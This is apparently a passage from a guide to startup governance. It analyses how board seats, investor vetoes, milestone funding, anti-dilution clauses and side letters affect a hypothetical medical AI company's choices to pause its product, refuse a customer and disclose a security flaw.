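| Side letter | The larger fund must hear of any serious incident within two business days |

The larger fund holds 65% of the preferred stock, so wherever the table mentions a majority of that stock, it means this one fund.

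Suppose the chief executive wants to pause the assistant for ten weeks to fix the dosing error, publish a security flaw 90 days after finding it, and refuse a clinic chain that provides 30% of revenue. The chain wants to use the assistant without a clinician checking its doses.

| Question | Ten-week pause | Refusing the chain | Publishing the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The chief executive at first, then the board | The chief executive, unless the board steps in | The head of security and the chief executive, unless the board steps in |
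| Who can veto it? | The investor directors, but only if it amounts to leaving the business | Nobody, unless the chain is a whole line of business | Nobody |
| Who can replace the chief executive? | Any three directors | Any three directors | Any three directors |
| Who can withhold money? | Both funds can keep the $10 million, and the larger can block a big loan | New investors, at the next round | New investors, at the next round |
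| Who can sell the company? | The larger fund, if a buyer wants the shares | The same | The same, possibly before publication |
| What has the law settled? | Directors must inform themselves and act in good faith | The company must honor any contract it has with the chain | The company may have to warn some people long before day 90 |

### The ten-week pause

If the investors and founders disagree, the independent director has the deciding vote on whether the pause continues. The veto over leaving a line of business probably doesn't apply to a ten-week repair, and using it would require both investor directors to refuse approval.

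But the company may run out of money before the directors' votes matter. It spends about $40,000 a day, so its $10 million lasts 250 days. Version 2 is due on day 180. If the engineers stop work on it for the ten weeks, the launch moves to day 250, the day the cash runs out. By then the milestone has expired and the investors owe nothing. The company could borrow $1 million without their consent, but that would last only 25 days.

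The funds could then offer the same $10 million on worse terms. Suppose the company has 100 million shares and the investors originally paid $1 for each of theirs. If they now pay 50 cents a share, an anti-dilution clause also increases the number of common shares they get for their old preferred stock. NVCA's term sheet uses this formula:

New conversion price = old conversion price × (A + B) ÷ (A + C)

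A is the number of shares before the sale, 100 million. B is the number the investors would have bought with the new money at the old conversion price, 10 million. C is the number they actually buy, 20 million. The conversion price falls from $1 to about 92 cents, so the investors' 40 million preferred shares now convert into 43.6 million common shares. With the 20 million new shares, they have 51.5% of the votes. If they had invested the milestone money at the original price, they would have had about 45%.

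A ten-week pause could therefore end the common stockholders' majority, even though no clause mentions pauses. The investors could then approve many of the board's proposed charter amendments without any votes from common stockholders. Delaware law would still give the common stockholders a separate vote on an amendment that harmed the special rights of their class.

The founders might look for a buyer who would finish the repair, but they may not be able to do so quietly. An optional covenant in the model investors' rights agreement from NVCA (2025) requires the company to share drafts of any sale documents, including agreements about managers' pay, with the investors' lawyer from the outset. The company also pays that lawyer's fees, up to a suggested cap of $150,000.

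### Refusing the clinic chain

The cash forecast leaves out revenue, so losing a customer cannot bring forward the projected date when the money runs out. If the company earns $200,000 a month, the chain pays $60,000 of that, or $720,000 a year. The company can still reach the version 2 launch without that revenue.

Refusing the chain would dilute existing shareholders more at the next round. Suppose a new investor would have put in $20 million at a pre-investment valuation of $100 million, but lowers that valuation to $90 million because revenue has fallen. The investor gets 18.2% of the company instead of 16.7%. The chief executive should give the board that estimate before refusing, because directors who first learn of the dilution from a prospective investor may wonder what else they haven't heard.

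The veto could matter if the company sold one product to hospitals and another to clinics, and this chain were the only clinic customer. Refusing the chain might then mean leaving the clinic business. The founders can avoid that argument by continuing to offer the clinic product to other clinics.

If the chain already has a contract, ending it early could make the company liable for damages. A term that lets the company suspend any customer who removes clinical checks would help more than changing the investors' documents.

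### Publishing the flaw

The side letter covers "serious incidents", and a flaw that nobody has exploited may not count as one. If the larger fund reads the phrase broadly, it will expect to hear about the flaw by day 2, 88 days before the public does. Either way, the fund may learn of the flaw from its director.

The fund may also own part of a competitor. A standard clause in NVCA's investors' rights agreement lets venture funds invest in competitors and help them, even if this harms the company. The fund must still keep the company's information confidential, and its director still owes the company fiduciary duties. The founders should therefore check the confidentiality clause before sending any details.

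Another optional covenant gives the company 180 days to make reasonable efforts to assess its security risks, protect its data and give access only to people who need it. Publishing the flaw might show that the company had neglected this promise, and an investor could claim a breach. But the same covenant gives the founders a good reason to tell the fund how serious the flaw is without explaining how to exploit it.

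The larger fund could try to sell the company before day 90, and a new owner could cancel publication. The fund would have to find a buyer quickly, and hiding a known flaw from that buyer could be fraud.

Neither the fund nor a buyer can waive the warnings the law requires. If an attacker has used the flaw to read patients' records, the federal health-privacy law HIPAA generally requires the company to tell affected clinics within 60 days of discovering the breach. European rules may require a report within 24 hours. A 90-day schedule is therefore safe only if nobody is known to have exploited the flaw, and someone should check for signs of an attack throughout the 90 days.

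### Changing one clause at a time

The next table changes one clause at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Ten-week pause | Refusing the chain | Publishing the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders choose the independent director | Investors probably can't win a board vote to relaunch or to dismiss the chief executive | Investors probably can't win a board vote to reverse it | The same |
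| Suspensions of up to 180 days need no consent | Investor directors can no longer argue that the pause is an exit | No change | No change |
| The milestone moves back by the length of a safety pause, up to 90 days | Investors owe $10 million when version 2 launches | No change | No change |
| Common stockholders must approve a forced sale | The larger fund needs the founders' agreement | The same | The same |

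Choosing the independent director affects the most answers, but it doesn't give the company more cash or stop a forced sale. The independent director must also use their own judgment, so the founders can't be certain how the director will vote.

The exception for suspensions changes little because a ten-week pause probably needs no consent anyway. It would do more if it also raised the limit on borrowing, but a bank might not lend to a company with no cash and no claim to the milestone payment.

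The charter would protect the exception better than the investors' rights agreement would. The company and the larger fund can usually amend that agreement together, so a board majority and that fund could remove the exception. The October 2025 edition also lists governance policies that the board must adopt and review each year. The founders could add the pause policy to that list and require the independent director's vote for any material change. The board could still decide to stop maintaining the policy altogether, so this protection would also be weaker than the charter's.

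The example company needs a 70-day milestone extension. According to Mondaq's *Milestone Money*, the NVCA documents include sample wording for extensions, partial payments and renegotiation, and the most founder-friendly deals may allow a 60-day grace period, which is 10 days too short. Even with a long enough extension, the company reaches the launch with no cash, and if the investors then take 14 days to pay, it is $560,000 short. The extension works only if the investors also advance the $2.8 million that the pause costs. Foley suggests asking whether the company needs more information to confirm that its investors will be able to make later payments.

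The founders' right to approve a sale can protect all three decisions, but it protects them much less when the cash runs out. On day 250, the founders might have to choose between the investors' buyer and bankruptcy.

No single change is enough to protect the pause, but two of them work well together. The milestone extension with early payment keeps the company running, and the common stockholders' vote stops the larger fund from selling it. The investors would then have to persuade the independent director to relaunch the assistant or help dismiss the chief executive.

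### Which changes to ask for first

These rankings are judgments about the ten-week pause at this company.

| Change | Effect | Likely resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone extension with early payment | Largest, because otherwise the company runs out of money around day 250 whatever the directors want | Second strongest, because investors risk $2.8 million before the launch |
| Founders choose the independent director | Second, because three directors could otherwise end the pause in one meeting | Strongest, because it covers every board decision, including the founders' pay and jobs |
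| Common stockholders approve a forced sale | Third, because it matters only if a buyer appears | Third, because investors lose some control over when they can sell |
| Exception for suspensions | Smallest, because the veto it removes probably doesn't apply | Weakest, because it costs investors little |

The founders should ask for the milestone extension first, then for the common stockholders' vote. NVCA's model drag-along includes optional wording for that vote, so the founders can present it as a standard choice. Goodwin reports that founders of the most sought-after AI companies have won vetoes over sales, and that such terms may spread as other founders cite them.

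The founders should not use much of their bargaining power to seek the right to choose the independent director by themselves, because a director whom both sides trust is a better check on both. The investors would also resist strongly, and that right would protect founders who refused to pause a dangerous product.

If the company had two years of cash, a ten-week pause would pose little danger to its survival, so the milestone extension would drop to third in the order. Only the independent director's seat and the vote on a sale affect the refusal and the publication.

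### Signs that a reading has gone wrong

The assessor should write down when the money runs out, when each payment falls due and when each right expires, then check how a delay would affect each of them. A reading with no dates probably leaves out cash. An assessor who counted only board seats would conclude that the independent director controls the example company's pause.

A charter with few vetoes is weak evidence that investors have few vetoes. Morrison Foerster's *Maintaining the Balance of Power in Venture-Backed Startups* (2024) says managers sometimes ask to move vetoes out of the charter to keep them off the public record. Investors who join late in a round may get extra governance rights in side letters, because changing the main documents would require new approvals from everyone else. Delaware's 2024 statute on contractual vetoes makes such rights easier to defend. Gibson Dunn's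 *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) says the statute also covers agreements signed before it took effect, except where a lawsuit was already pending or finished.

An assessor should therefore ask for every side letter. NVCA's *Voting Agreement* (2025) takes its definition of "Side Letters" from the stock purchase agreement, so that agreement is a good place to start. The company's lawyer should also confirm in writing that the set is complete.

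NVCA's *Certificate of Incorporation* includes an option that requires a majority of the investor directors then seated to approve certain acts. The example company has two investor directors, and a majority of two is two, so either could block the act. If one seat were empty, the remaining investor director would decide alone. In the April 2024 investors' rights agreement, the approval list applied only while an investor director's seat was filled, so an empty seat could suspend the veto.

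It also matters who can waive a clause that seems to restrain investors. NVCA's term sheet includes an optional "pay-to-play" clause, which converts an investor's preferred stock into common stock if the investor doesn't buy its share of a later round. Holders of the agreed share of preferred stock can waive this clause, so at the example company the larger fund could excuse itself. That weakens the clause as a reason for investors to support a company during a pause.

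Vetoes can also appear under technical headings. In the section on registration rights, which let investors include their shares in a public offering, NVCA warns drafters against accidentally letting one investor block the issuing of new stock. A company with such a clause could need that investor's consent to raise rescue money even if its charter did not require it.

Investors may have many rights that a short term sheet doesn't list. For Series B and later rounds, NVCA suggests saying that terms will be "consistent with prior rounds" instead of listing them all. It also warns that the parties often keep negotiating between the term sheet and closing. Anyone reading a two-page Series B term sheet therefore also needs the signed Series A documents, and should check the final Series B documents once they exist.
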